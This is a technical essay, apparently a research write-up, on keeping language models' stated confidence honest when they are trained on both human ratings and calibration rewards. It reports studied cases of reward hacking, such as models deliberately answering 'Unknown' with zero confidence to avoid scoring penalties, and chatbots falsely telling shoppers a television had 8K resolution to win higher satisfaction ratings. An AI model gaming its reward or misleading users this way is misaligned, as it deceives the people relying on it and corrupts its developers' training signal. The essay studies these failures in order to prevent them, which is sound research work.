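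This is better than one might expect, but it is weak evidence about ratings of single answers. The advisers in the photograph studies were wrong five times in a row, so they looked overconfident rather than unlucky. People might react much more mildly to a single forecast that gave a bill an 80% chance of passing if the bill then failed.

No one compared two high confidence levels either, such as 90% and 99%. Under the Brier score, moving from 90% to 99% loses about 17 times as much if the claim is wrong as it gains if the claim is right. To match that ratio, raters who gave a right claim just 0.1 points more at 99% than at 90% would have to give a wrong claim 1.7 points less, on a five-point scale that spans only four points. People probably don't make distinctions that fine, and the penalties needed for honesty are largest near certainty.

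People may also penalize confidence only when they can tie it to a particular claim. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, compared confidence expressed in words with confidence expressed through manner, such as tone of voice and posture. Both made a good first impression. After participants learned how poorly the confident people had performed, they rated those who had stated their confidence in words below cautious people, but still rated those who had only acted confident above cautious people. A confident manner lost this advantage when it was clearly tied to a claim that could prove false. The researchers attribute the difference to plausible deniability, since a loud voice doesn't commit the speaker to a specific probability, such as 70% or 95%.

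An assertive writing style might affect raters the way confident speech and posture do. If a model writes a page of very certain prose but gives a bill only a 60% chance of passing, a rater who knows the bill failed may find little to object to, because the number was modest. Extending a finding about speech and posture to prose is a guess, but it suggests that raters who know the outcome would penalize an overconfident number more than an overconfident tone.

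### People who use AI answers

Two experiments show how people react to an AI's confidence when they have to act on its answers. In one, Zhou and colleagues ran a trivia game in which players saw a question about a country's capital and an answer from an AI agent called Marvin. Players could rely on the answer, gaining a point if it was right and losing one if it was wrong, or look up the capital later for no points. Each interactive version had 25 players and 50 rounds, with feedback after every round. In the overconfident version, Marvin gave five wrong answers in confident language during the first 20 rounds. After that, its confident answers were always right and its hedged ones always wrong.

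In the first 20 rounds, players relied on 81% of the confident answers, of which 66% were right. This was sensible under the game's scoring, although Zhou and colleagues call it overreliance. Relying on an answer with a 66% chance of being right earns 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32 points on average, while looking it up earns nothing. A player who couldn't tell which confident answers were right should therefore have relied on all of them.

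The later rounds provide better evidence of harm. Players who met the overconfident Marvin averaged 86% in the last 30 rounds, compared with 97% over the whole game for players whose Marvin was well calibrated throughout. Players who started with an underconfident Marvin recovered completely, from 66% to 98%. The overconfident start also made players more willing to rely on hedged answers (9% against 3% in a control), although every hedged answer they saw was wrong. The groups were small, and the researchers removed the worst-performing fifth of the players.

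These players did react to confident errors, but they remained distrustful after the errors stopped, even of answers that deserved trust. If raters behave the same way, their rating of an answer will depend partly on the errors they saw before it. A reward model given each answer separately would learn that leftover distrust as if it were a judgment of the answer itself.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) examined judgments that people made without learning the outcome. In recordings of a puzzle task, a person described a piece and an AI model picked one from a set of 24 similar pieces. The AI picked the right piece only about 36% of the time. The researchers asked 210 people to take the place of the person giving instructions and say what they would do after each pick. Each participant saw one of five versions.

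| What participants saw | Accepted right picks | Accepted wrong picks |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The same, with hedges on some wrong picks | 74% | 36% |
| The same, with hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

With only the original message, participants couldn't distinguish right picks from wrong ones. They declined 22% of the wrong picks, far below the half that the illustration requires. The precise description raised this to 43%, and the view of the board raised it to 70%. Better evidence can therefore lead raters to decline more than half of the wrong picks before any outcome is known. However, participants who saw the board also declined 35% of the right picks, up from 21%.

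The effect of the hedges depended on where they were placed. In one version, Poelitz and colleagues used the known answers to put hedges only on wrong picks, covering about half of them. Acceptance of those picks fell from 59% to 34%, a statistically significant drop. In another version, they asked the model how likely each piece was to be the intended one and added a hedge whenever its probabilities were spread widely. This put hedges on 29 wrong picks and 13 right ones, so 69% were on wrong picks, compared with about 64% expected from random placement. Acceptance fell from 87% to 49% for the hedged right picks, a larger drop than the fall from 57% to 41% for the hedged wrong picks. The figure for right picks is based on few picks, and the researchers didn't test it for significance.

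Hedges lowered acceptance in both versions, which is a problem if developers train models on such judgments. The well-placed hedges helped people avoid errors but lowered acceptance of those answers by 25 points, so a model rewarded for acceptance would score higher without them. A rater who later saw the correct piece would have a reason to give the hedge credit, as participants did for the cautious witness whose identification was wrong.

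### Training on hindsight ratings

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, turned this idea into a training method. The name stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. They trained chatbots to advise shoppers, restaurant customers and students choosing a course. In the shopping version, the chatbot sees a table of three products with their features and prices, some of which may be unspecified. The user can't see the features and must ask. Training then goes through these steps:

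1. A simulated user asks about a feature, such as 8K resolution, and decides whether to buy one of the products.
2. A second language model, the "world model", simulates what happens next, such as the buyer finding out whether the television has 8K resolution.
3. A simulated evaluator compares two such interactions, knowing their outcomes, and picks the better one.
4. The developers train the chatbot on these choices with PPO or DPO, as they would with ordinary preference ratings.

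The baseline method was identical except that the evaluator chose before learning the outcome. Both methods used 10,000 training comparisons for each task, and Llama-3.1-70B served as the user, the evaluator and, in the main experiments, the world model.

Liang and colleagues measured the user's benefit with a score they call true utility. It is 0 if the user buys nothing and −1 if the product lacks the required feature. Otherwise it is the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B in the shopping task, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

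| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, rating before the outcome | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, rating after a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, rating before the outcome | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, rating after a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

A chatbot trained on ratings given before the outcome was known satisfied almost every simulated user but left most of them with the wrong product. In one example, it told a user that two televisions had 8K resolution, while the chatbot trained with hindsight correctly said that none did.

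The researchers then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B, trained with DPO, on 200 people. Buyers rated the chatbot after deciding and again after learning whether the product met their requirement. They could then return the product.

| Training of the chatbot | First rating (1 to 5) | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Regretted the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings before the outcome | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
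| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People's ratings before they knew the outcome barely distinguished the two chatbots, so a developer who looked only at those ratings would have had no reason to choose the more truthful one. After people learned the outcome, their ratings of the two differed by about 0.8 standard deviations, as did the chatbots' true utility.

The preferences used in training came from a language model, so the experiment doesn't show how strongly real people's immediate ratings would have pushed the chatbot toward false claims. Liang and colleagues also measured false statements and poor purchases, not stated probabilities, so it remains unknown whether hindsight ratings would lower a stated probability from, say, 80% to 60%.

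Their theory explains why hindsight should help. A rater who judges immediately has to predict the outcome, and the chatbot can raise its reward by making that prediction too optimistic. With hindsight simulation, the outcome comes from a world model. If the world model isn't given the conversation, the chatbot can't change the model's prediction of how a given choice will turn out. An inaccurate simulation then adds errors to the reward, but the chatbot can't increase those errors in its own favor.

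The researchers also prove a result about how long raters should wait. Suppose benefits arrive step by step, each one lies between r_min and r_max, and a benefit one step later counts γ times as much, with γ below 1. If the rater sees N steps of real consequences, the comparison between two answers can be wrong by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and a range of 1, this limit is 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. An error of 0.05 would change a 50% chance of preferring one answer by only about one percentage point. The result is less useful for the bill, because the decisive information may all arrive in the last week of December. Even after following the news until October, a rater may be unable to say whether 60% or 80% was closer.

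### When the simulated outcome is wrong

When outcomes are simulated, the reward depends on the world model's probabilities. If the world model gives the bill a 75% chance, the bill passes in 75% of the simulated futures, and a proper scoring rule applied to them gives the highest average reward for stating 75%, whatever the true chance is. Simulation would then replace the effect of the raters' preference for confidence with the world model's error. That is an improvement if the error is smaller than the overstatement it replaces, which was 20 points with k = 0.4 and λ = 1. World-model errors may also go in both directions and partly cancel across claims, while a preference for confidence always pushes stated probabilities upward.

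Liang and colleagues tested how much simulation quality matters by having Llama-2-7B simulate outcomes for its own training. With PPO, true utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate ratings. But the outcome in their task was whether a listed product had a listed feature, which takes little skill to simulate. Simulating whether a bill will pass is as hard as forecasting it, and a model that simulates the outcomes of its own forecasts would mostly learn to make forecasts that match its simulations.

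Protecting against manipulation also requires keeping the conversation out of the world model's input. This is easy for a television, because the product table contains everything the simulation needs. For the bill, developers might want to include the page about committee votes, since it contains relevant evidence. A one-sided page could then raise the simulated chance of passage, and the model being trained would again get a higher reward for writing persuasively.

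### Claims that resolve late or never

Real outcomes avoid these problems but often arrive too late. PPO learns from answers that a recent version of the model wrote, and a forecast from March may not resolve until December, when the developers have long since moved to another version. If they train in the meantime, the preference reward counts for every claim and the calibration reward only for those that have resolved. Suppose a share s of claims has resolved, and the model can't tell which ones will. The best number to state under the Brier score becomes

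q = p + k/(2λs).

With k = 0.4 and λ = 1, the overstatement is 20 percentage points when every claim resolves in time and 40 when half do. In the second case, the model would state the 60% claim as certain.

The claims that resolve early may also be unrepresentative. A bill that passes in June resolves in June, but a bill that merely fails to pass resolves only when the year ends. If developers trained in September on all resolved claims, every one of them could be a bill that passed, and even a perfect scoring rule would teach the model to state 100%. In general, if a share s₁ of right claims and s₀ of wrong claims have resolved, the scoring rule pays best for

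q = ps₁/(ps₁ + (1 − p)s₀).

If claims have a true 60% chance of being right, and 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones have resolved, then 75% of the resolved claims are right. Developers can prevent this distortion by waiting until every claim in a group has passed its deadline before using any of them, including those that resolved early.

A model's advice can also affect whether anyone learns the outcome. When Liang and colleagues tested shopping advice on people, those who bought nothing received no further information, so nobody found out whether the chatbot had wrongly talked them out of a good purchase. With the bill, everyone learns the outcome whether or not they believed the forecast.

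Developers can avoid waiting for outcomes by training models on questions that have already been resolved. For example, they can take a bill from an earlier year, give the model only documents from before the vote, ask for the probability that the bill passes, and score the answer immediately. Raters can judge the same answer before and after seeing the result. This would also provide the missing data on how much people penalize a single error at different levels of confidence.

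The main danger is that the model may have memorized the outcomes during pretraining. Suppose it has memorized the outcomes of half the training bills, predicts the rest correctly 60% of the time, and can't tell the two groups apart. It will be right about 80% of the time overall, so the calibration reward will teach it to state 80% confidence. On new bills, where it has no memorized outcomes, it will be right only 60% of the time. This is the same 20-point overstatement as in the earlier example, but it occurs without any raters.

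Developers can avoid this by using only events that happened after the model's training text ends, but then they have few long-range claims. If the text ends in June and training starts in December, no usable claim can span more than six months. A model trained on such claims gets no direct feedback on forecasts for the following year. Developers also need to check the supplied documents, because someone may have later added the result to a page written before the vote.

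Some claims never resolve. The argument about the bill might also include the claim that the new law would lower rents by 5% within three years. Nobody can observe that effect, because it is the difference between rents with the law and rents without it, and only one of the two will occur. Only the preference reward applies to such a claim, and if that reward rises with confidence, only the penalty for drifting from the starting model keeps the stated probability below 100%. A model that recognizes claims of this kind could learn to give honest probabilities for votes while still expressing certainty about effects on rents.

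Calibration learned on other questions may carry over to these claims, as it did in part for Damani and colleagues, but nobody can check that directly. Developers could estimate how much carries over by leaving one category of resolvable claims, such as court rulings, out of the calibration reward while keeping it in the preference ratings. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy on court rulings would show how well calibrated the model is on a subject where only raters' preferences have shaped its confidence.

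## How much weight to give the calibration reward

The calibration weight λ has to be large compared with the confidence slope k, or the model will overstate its confidence. It should also be no larger than the correctness reward w, or a deliberately wrong answer may earn the model more reward than an honest attempt. Developers can meet both conditions by raising λ and w together, but the ratings then have less influence on the other qualities they measure.

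### The lower limit

Under the Brier score, the model overstates its confidence by k/(2λ). To keep the overstatement below some tolerance ε, developers need

λ ≥ k/(2ε).

Showing raters the same answer with two different stated confidences gives an estimate of k. Suppose 60% of raters choose the version stated at 90% over the version stated at 50%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward difference between the two versions is ln(60/40), or about 0.405. The stated confidences differ by 0.4, so k is 0.405/0.4, or about 1.01. Keeping the overstatement below 5 points then requires a λ of about 10. In the earlier example, where 65 raters in 100 preferred the 80% version of the bill argument to the 60% version, k was about 3.1, so the same limit would require a λ of about 31.

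A small sample gives a very rough estimate of k. If the 60% came from 100 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0 to 2. With 1,000 comparisons, it would run from 0.70 to 1.33, so the required λ would be between 7 and 13.

The reward model's slope matters more than the raters', because the reward model supplies the scores during training and can exaggerate a slight human tendency. A developer could estimate this slope by repeating Leng and colleagues' test, which gave the reward model identical answers with different confidence scores, and recording the gap in reward. Leng and colleagues also ran the test without the instruction that asks for a confidence score, in case the instruction influenced the reward model. It would be sensible to test several confidence levels, since the slope may vary and λ has to be large enough for the steepest part.

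### The upper limit

Now leave the preference reward out and suppose that a right answer earns w, in addition to the Brier reward with weight λ. An honest attempt with a true chance p earns on average

wp − λp(1 − p).

The model could instead give an answer that it knows to be wrong and state 0% confidence. It would lose the correctness reward, but its Brier penalty would be zero, so it would earn exactly 0. The honest attempt earns more only if

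p > 1 − w/λ.

If λ is no larger than w, an honest attempt with any chance of success earns more on average than being wrong on purpose. With λ = 2 and w = 1, the chance of success must be above 50%. An attempt with a 60% chance earns 0.6 − 2 × 0.24 = 0.12 on average, but one with a 30% chance earns 0.3 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12, so the model does better by being wrong on purpose. Setting λ = 10 and w = 1 would meet the lower limit, but the model would then make an honest attempt only when its chance of success was above 90%.

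An answer like "Unknown" tells a reader less than a best guess given with 30% confidence, and a model that stops attempting hard questions gets no practice at them. Even so, some developers may want a model to decline hard questions and could see this threshold as useful.

A preference for confidence raises the upper limit slightly. The model can state higher confidence when it makes an honest attempt, which earns more preference reward. The threshold becomes 1 − (w + k)/λ, as long as the best confidence to state is below 100%. With λ = 10 and both w and k equal to 1, the threshold falls from 90% to 80%. Raters may also dislike the deliberate error itself. With these weights, the error's largest advantage over an honest attempt is 1.6 points, so the error would no longer earn more reward if at least 83% of raters preferred the honest attempt for reasons other than its stated confidence. Raters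 would probably reject "Unknown" that often, but they might not recognize a plausible wrong answer.

The upper limit applies only when the model chooses what to claim. If someone asks for the chance that a particular bill passes, the model can't make that claim false, and it can improve its expected calibration reward only by forecasting better or reporting more honestly. The limit does apply to the page of argument before the forecast, because the model decides which claims about committee votes to include.

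### Equal weights in practice

Damani and colleagues proved the upper limit in a more general form. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), uses w = 1 and λ = 1:

reward = a − (q − a)².

The theorem has two parts. For any answer, the expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence equals p, the answer's true chance of being right. Among answers with honest confidence, the expected reward is highest for the one most likely to be right. When the correctness and calibration rewards each have a weight of 1, an answer with honest confidence gets an average reward of p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p.

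For a general penalty S(q, a), the second part holds if and only if

S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ w for every p.

The left side is the extra penalty for a right answer over a wrong one at the same stated confidence. It is positive at low confidence, because a right answer is then unexpected. If the model reports p honestly, the expected reward changes with p at a rate of w minus this extra penalty. Under the Brier score, the extra penalty is 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1. Under the logarithmic score, it is ln((1 − p)/p), which is 4.6 at 1% confidence and grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no finite w can offset it at every p.

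Damani and colleagues showed the failure with a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw or answer "−1" with zero confidence. With the logarithmic score, the model answered "−1" to nearly every question, so its ECE was 0.00 and its accuracy was zero. With the Brier score, it kept guessing and reached 34.4% accuracy and an ECE of 0.02.

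In the main experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a numerical confidence rating. The last row of the table comes from a separate run that started from the correctness-trained model.

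| Reward | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Accuracy on six other sets | ECE on six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier (RLCR) | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Correctness and logarithmic | 59.5% | 0.07 | 0.68 | 53.6% | 0.21 |
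| Brier only | 0% | 0.00 | n/a | 0% | 0.00 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA, while accuracy fell by 0.9 points, which is within the sampling error of a test with 1,000 questions or fewer. The calibration improvement came mostly from the reward. Asking the correctness-trained model to analyze its uncertainty lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model still had an ECE of 0.09 without the analysis. On math problems, RLCR lowered ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 and barely changed accuracy.

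The same weights worked less well on another model, Qwen3-8B, whose ECE on HotpotQA was 0.23 after RLCR, compared with 0.36 after training on correctness alone. This still exceeds the 5-point tolerance used above, even though no raters were favoring higher confidence. So a λ that satisfies the formula doesn't guarantee that training will reach the target.

Equal weights also have a practical interpretation, which *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives. Suppose a user acts on an answer only if its stated confidence q exceeds a threshold t. Acting is worth 1 − t if the answer is right and −t if it is wrong, and not acting is worth 0. If users' thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average value, multiplied by 2, is 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, which is the RLCR reward. Developers who expect most users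 to demand high confidence would weight the thresholds differently and get a different proper scoring rule.

### Deliberate errors in training

Damani and colleagues saw no deliberate errors on HotpotQA when they combined correctness with the logarithmic score, and suggested that the problem depends on the data and the size of the model. Tan and colleagues went on to find it on ordinary question sets. They call a reward scheme "non-hackable" if it meets three conditions:

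1. Higher confidence earns more for a right answer and less for a wrong one.
2. Stating the true chance earns the highest expected reward.
3. The expected reward of an honest model rises with its chance of being right.

If a proper scheme rewards confidence this way, the third condition needs checking only at almost zero confidence, where a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one. With the Brier score, the right answer earns w − λ there and the wrong one earns 0, so λ can't exceed w.

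The researchers tested λ = 1 and λ = 2 with w = 1. The table shows Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on the easier questions of DeepMath, a set of difficult math problems, and on a version of HotpotQA from which they randomly removed two paragraphs.

| Reward | DeepMath, easier | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 53.1% | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| With Brier, λ = 1 | 51.1% | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
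| With Brier, λ = 2 | 0.0% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| With logarithmic, λ = 1 | 0.0% | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| With logarithmic, λ = 0.19 | 53.3% | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |

With λ = 2, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy HotpotQA questions and more than half on hard ones, which is consistent with it giving up on questions it is unlikely to get right. Tan and colleagues found that it gave answers such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On DeepMath, the model gave up almost completely.

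But on BigMath, another set of math problems, λ = 2 did no noticeable damage. Accuracy on the hard questions was 31.9%, compared with 32.3% when only correctness was rewarded, even though most of those questions should have been below the 50% threshold. One possible explanation is that a model can't tell at first which questions it will get right, so whether giving up earns more reward depends on its average chance of being right across the whole set. That average was well above 50% on BigMath and below it on DeepMath. If this is right, a λ that caused no trouble on an easy training set could still ruin accuracy on a harder one.

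Restricting stated confidence to between a and 1 − a can make a logarithmic score safe by limiting the penalty (last row of the table). The condition becomes λ ≤ w/ln((1 − a)/a), or λ ≤ 0.19w for a = 1/203. The logarithmic score meets the lower limit with about half the λ of the Brier score, because its pull is at least twice as strong. But with confidence limited to 1–99%, k = 1.01 and ε = 0.05, the logarithmic score still needs a w of about 23, compared with about 10 for the Brier score.

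### Rules that penalize overstatement more

Developers who can't raise λ can change the shape of the scoring rule instead. Tan and colleagues' non-hackable schemes differ in how strictly they penalize small overstatements, and the equal-weight Brier scheme falls in the middle.

With a preference reward, the stated confidence that earns the most reward depends on the calibration scheme. Under a scheme with pull |h(q)|, the model overstates its confidence by k/|h(q)|. A scheme that favors underconfidence has a stronger pull near certainty, so the model overstates less there than under the Brier score, which allows many claims to be stated at 100%. The table applies Tan and colleagues' formulas with k = 0.4. A confident right answer earns about the same under all four schemes.

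| Scheme | States 60% as | States 80% as | States 90% as | Accuracy on easier DeepMath questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence-4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 53.2% |
| Brier, equal weights | 80% | 100% | 100% | 51.1% |
| Underconfidence-4 | 73% | 89% | 97% | 49.5% |
| Brier-log hybrid | 71% | 86% | 93% | 33.1% |

The accuracies come from training without a preference reward. Underconfidence-4 looks like a good compromise, since it preserves most of the differences between high-confidence claims and loses a little accuracy on DeepMath and almost none on the other sets. The hybrid, which adds q to every reward and ln(1 − q) to wrong answers, discourages overstatement more strongly but did much worse on DeepMath. Its penalty for a confident error has no limit, which may have made training on difficult problems unstable.

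### What a nominal weight means in practice

So far, λ, k and w have all been in the same units. In practice, a developer who sets each reward's weight to 1 may be giving the rewards very different influence.

Reward-model scores have no fixed range, and multiplying them all by 3 also multiplies k by 3. Some developers bound the scores, and *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) gives a reason to do so. It found that scores at first tracked how often an AI judge preferred an answer, but that the relationship weakened at the highest scores. Bounding also changes k. The logistic function σ, for example, has a slope of 0.25 at a score of 0 and about 0.105 at a score of 2, so passing scores through it shrinks a k of 1.01 to about 0.25 at the first score and 0.11 at the second. A smaller k lowers the required λ, but bounding also reduces the influence of every other quality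 that raters care about.

Group normalization causes larger problems. Bereket and Leskovec traced severe overconfidence to the step in which standard GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. The effect is most extreme in a group of two answers. Suppose one answer gives the bill a 70% chance of passing and the other 90%, and the true chance is 60%. The 90% answer scores 0.08 better if the bill passes and 0.32 worse if it fails, so the 70% answer has the better Brier score on average. After normalization, the better answer always has an advantage (the number that determines how strongly training reinforces it) of 0.71 and the worse one −0.71, whatever the size of the gap. The 90% answer then gets 0.71 six times out of ten and −0.71 the other four, so training pushes the model toward 90%.

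*EmoCaliber* (2025) reports the same problem in a model that identifies emotions in images. With a calibration reward and standard GRPO, most stated confidences ended up above 90%. Removing the division and switching to a logarithmic reward together fixed this, but the results don't show how much each change contributed.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes another problem with normalizing a sum of rewards. Suppose an answer can earn 0 or 1 for each of two qualities. If one answer in a pair earns 0 in total and the other earns 1, their advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. These advantages don't change if the second answer earns 2, so training reinforces it no more for having both qualities than for having one. GDPO instead normalizes each reward separately, adds the results using the chosen weights, and normalizes the sum again over the whole batch. Before this last step, the second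 answer's advantage is twice as large when it has both qualities as when it has one. In tests on tool use, math and coding, GDPO generally did better than GRPO.

Normalizing each reward separately changes the effective value of λ. Suppose that, among answers to one question, the preference reward has a standard deviation of 1, the correctness reward 0.5 and the Brier reward 0.2. Dividing each reward by its standard deviation makes nominal weights of 1 behave roughly like λ = 5 and w = 2. This helps λ meet its lower limit but pushes it above its upper limit, because λ is now larger than w. The effective weights also differ from question to question. If all the answers state nearly the same confidence, the Brier reward may have a standard deviation of only 0.02, and a nominal λ of 1 then behaves like 50.

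GDPO also divides the calibration reward by a standard deviation that depends on the outcome, and this division caused the overconfidence that Bereket and Leskovec found. If the rewards were simply added together, variation in the preference reward would partly mask the effect, but GDPO would leave it at full strength. Liu and colleagues didn't test calibration, so this is a prediction.

Dropping the division altogether has its own risks. In Liu and colleagues' tool-use experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained without the division followed the required output format 0% of the time, against 76% with standard GRPO and 81% with GDPO. Damani and colleagues also dropped the division, but their models followed the format almost perfectly, so the failure isn't inevitable. A developer could also divide each reward by a constant measured once before training, which would put the rewards on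 comparable scales without making the divisor depend on whether a claim proved right.

Even when the units are clear, changing a weight may have little effect. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve math problems in at most 4,000 tokens, with one reward for correctness and one for length. Cutting the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers to competition problems by no more than 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. They think the smaller cuts had little effect because the length reward was much easier to earn than the correctness reward. A reward for confident answers is probably easy to earn too, because a model can learn to raise all its confidence scores more easily than it can learn which claims deserve high ones.

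Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With GDPO, accuracy on the AIME competition problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7%. If developers did the same with the part of the preference reward that depends on confidence, the model would maximize its expected reward by stating a confidence of p(1 + k/(2λ)). With k = 0.4 and λ = 1, it would state 72% confidence in the 60% claim instead of 80%. This reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it, and it requires knowing whether the answer is correct.

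### Weights that change during training

A fixed λ may be too high early in training, when a model gets few answers right and would lose little reward by giving up on correct answers. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, therefore raised their calibration weight from 0.8 to 1.2 during training, with a correctness weight of 1. Their calibration reward gives credit to right answers for agreeing with other answers to the same question and to wrong answers for disagreeing. It doesn't use stated confidence numbers, so the Brier limit doesn't apply to it directly. Used alone, it cut accuracy to about 3% within 2,000 training examples.

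The schedule made little difference. ECE started at about 0.30 and ended at 0.115 when the weight rose along an S-shaped curve, 0.118 when it stayed constant and 0.125 when it rose linearly. With a Brier reward and a preference for confidence, a schedule could delay the incentive to give up, but the final weights would still determine which answers get the highest reward. If λ ended above w, deliberate errors would again raise the model's reward.

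Developers can also let the training results adjust the weights. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, tested nine ways of combining rewards for accuracy, clarity and conciseness on math problems. In 19 of 30 runs, accuracy fell from its peak while another objective improved. They show that a small training step improves a reward if it has a positive covariance with the total score, meaning that answers with higher total scores also tend to score higher on that reward.

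This gives developers a check they can run during training. For example, with k = 1.01, the 80% version of the bill argument gains about 0.20 in preference reward over the 60% version and loses 0.04λ in calibration reward. If λ is below about 5, the 80% version has the higher total, so the next training step makes calibration worse, while a higher λ improves it.

Lu and Jiang's method, COVER, raises a reward's weight whenever its covariance with the training signal falls below a target. On one small model, final accuracy was 43.5% with COVER and 35.8% with fixed weights. However, COVER never lowers a weight after raising it, and it didn't reliably prevent accuracy from collapsing in a larger model. If applied to the calibration reward, COVER would need a rule that raises w along with λ.

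Sahoo proposes treating calibration as a constraint. Developers maximize the preference reward while keeping ECE no more than a chosen margin above the starting model's. The usual method, Lagrangian relaxation, raises λ while ECE is above this limit and lowers it when ECE is below. With k = 1.01 and a limit of 5 points of overstatement, λ would settle near 10 without anyone estimating k, and it would adjust if k changed.

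If the starting model is already badly overconfident, as Leng and colleagues' models were, a constraint set relative to that model preserves the overconfidence, so a fixed limit would be safer. A model can also easily satisfy a constraint on ECE alone without answering correctly. The model that Damani and colleagues trained only on the Brier score had an ECE of zero and no correct answers. Developers would also need to constrain accuracy or make w rise with λ.

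### The cost to everything else that raters judge

Suppose developers choose λ = w = 10 to limit the overstatement to 5 points. If the three rewards vary independently, with the same standard deviations as before, the preference reward accounts for about 3% of the variance in the total, compared with 78% when λ = w = 1. Scaling all the rewards down doesn't help, because λ = w = 10 is equivalent to leaving both at 1 and multiplying the ratings by 0.1.

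With λ = w, an honest attempt earns wp², so raising the chance of being right from 60% to 70% adds 0.13w to the reward. At w = 1, this is enough to outweigh the preference of 53% of raters for another version's other qualities, and at w = 10, the preference of 79%. That may be worthwhile for factual questions. But the ratings also cover clarity, tone and harmful advice, and a developer probably wouldn't want a model to write a much less readable page about the bill to make a claim slightly more reliable. The less the ratings depend on stated confidence, the smaller λ can be, and the more influence the ratings keep over these other qualities.

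A larger λ does reduce the starting model's influence. In the earlier example, the penalty for drifting from the starting model kept the forecast for the bill at 89.5% with λ = 1. With λ = 10 and the same penalty, the forecast would be about 81%.

Raising λ helps less when answers are long. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) argues that a Brier reward gives a weak and unstable signal in long-form writing, because sampled answers make different claims, which account for most of the difference in their rewards. One page about the bill may score better than another because it makes safer claims, even if its confidence is no better calibrated. Raising λ amplifies these differences as much as the ones due to calibration.

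No published experiment appears to have varied λ while training a model on both a scoring rule and human preferences. Tan and colleagues varied the weight of the Brier score without a preference reward, and Leng and colleagues used a preference reward without a proper scoring rule. Ma and colleagues varied a different coefficient, also called λ, which balances a calibration target for individual answers against one for groups. They got the best calibration when it was between 0.25 and 0.5.

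The missing experiment would be fairly simple. Developers could measure k on their reward model, train copies of a language model with λ = w = 1, 3, 10 and 30, and compare the confidence levels they state. If k is 1.01, the formula predicts that the four copies will state 100%, 77%, 65% and 62% confidence in a claim that warrants 60%. Ratings of the same answers with the confidence statements removed would show how much each increase in λ had reduced their quality.

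## Scoring the answer and its stated confidence separately

Developers need a large calibration weight λ only because the preference reward rises with stated confidence. If they can bring the slope of that rise, k, close to zero, the stated confidence q = p + k/(2λ) stays close to p for any positive λ, and the ratings still influence clarity, tone and everything else. One way to reduce k is Fein and colleagues' projection, which removes a hedging direction from the reward model's internal state. Leng and colleagues found that reward models give higher rewards to high confidence scores, and they tried three other ways to reduce k.

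### PPO-M, PPO-C and CDPO

PPO-M retrains the reward model before PPO begins:

1. Leng and colleagues collected pairs of chosen and rejected answers from 12 public datasets. Where the datasets included quality scores, they kept only pairs with a clear difference. In math data, both answers in a pair often reach the same result, and it would be misleading to teach the reward model that one of them deserves low confidence.
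2. As in their test of reward models, they added a confidence request to each prompt and made two copies of each answer, one with a random high score (7 to 10) and one with a random low score.
3. They fine-tuned the reward model to score the high-confidence copy higher for chosen answers and the low-confidence copy higher for rejected answers.

The loss for each pair is

−ln σ(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − ln σ(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high)).

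This doesn't set k to zero for every answer. During PPO, the reward model has to predict from the text alone whether an answer would be chosen. Suppose 60% of answers like a certain one were chosen in the training pairs. The loss is then lowest when the high-confidence copy scores ln(60/40) ≈ 0.41 more than the low-confidence copy. At 50% the two copies score the same, and at 40% the low-confidence copy scores 0.41 more. So k becomes positive for answers that look good and negative for answers that look bad. The reward model also can't learn from the random scores whether a good answer should get a 7 or a 10.

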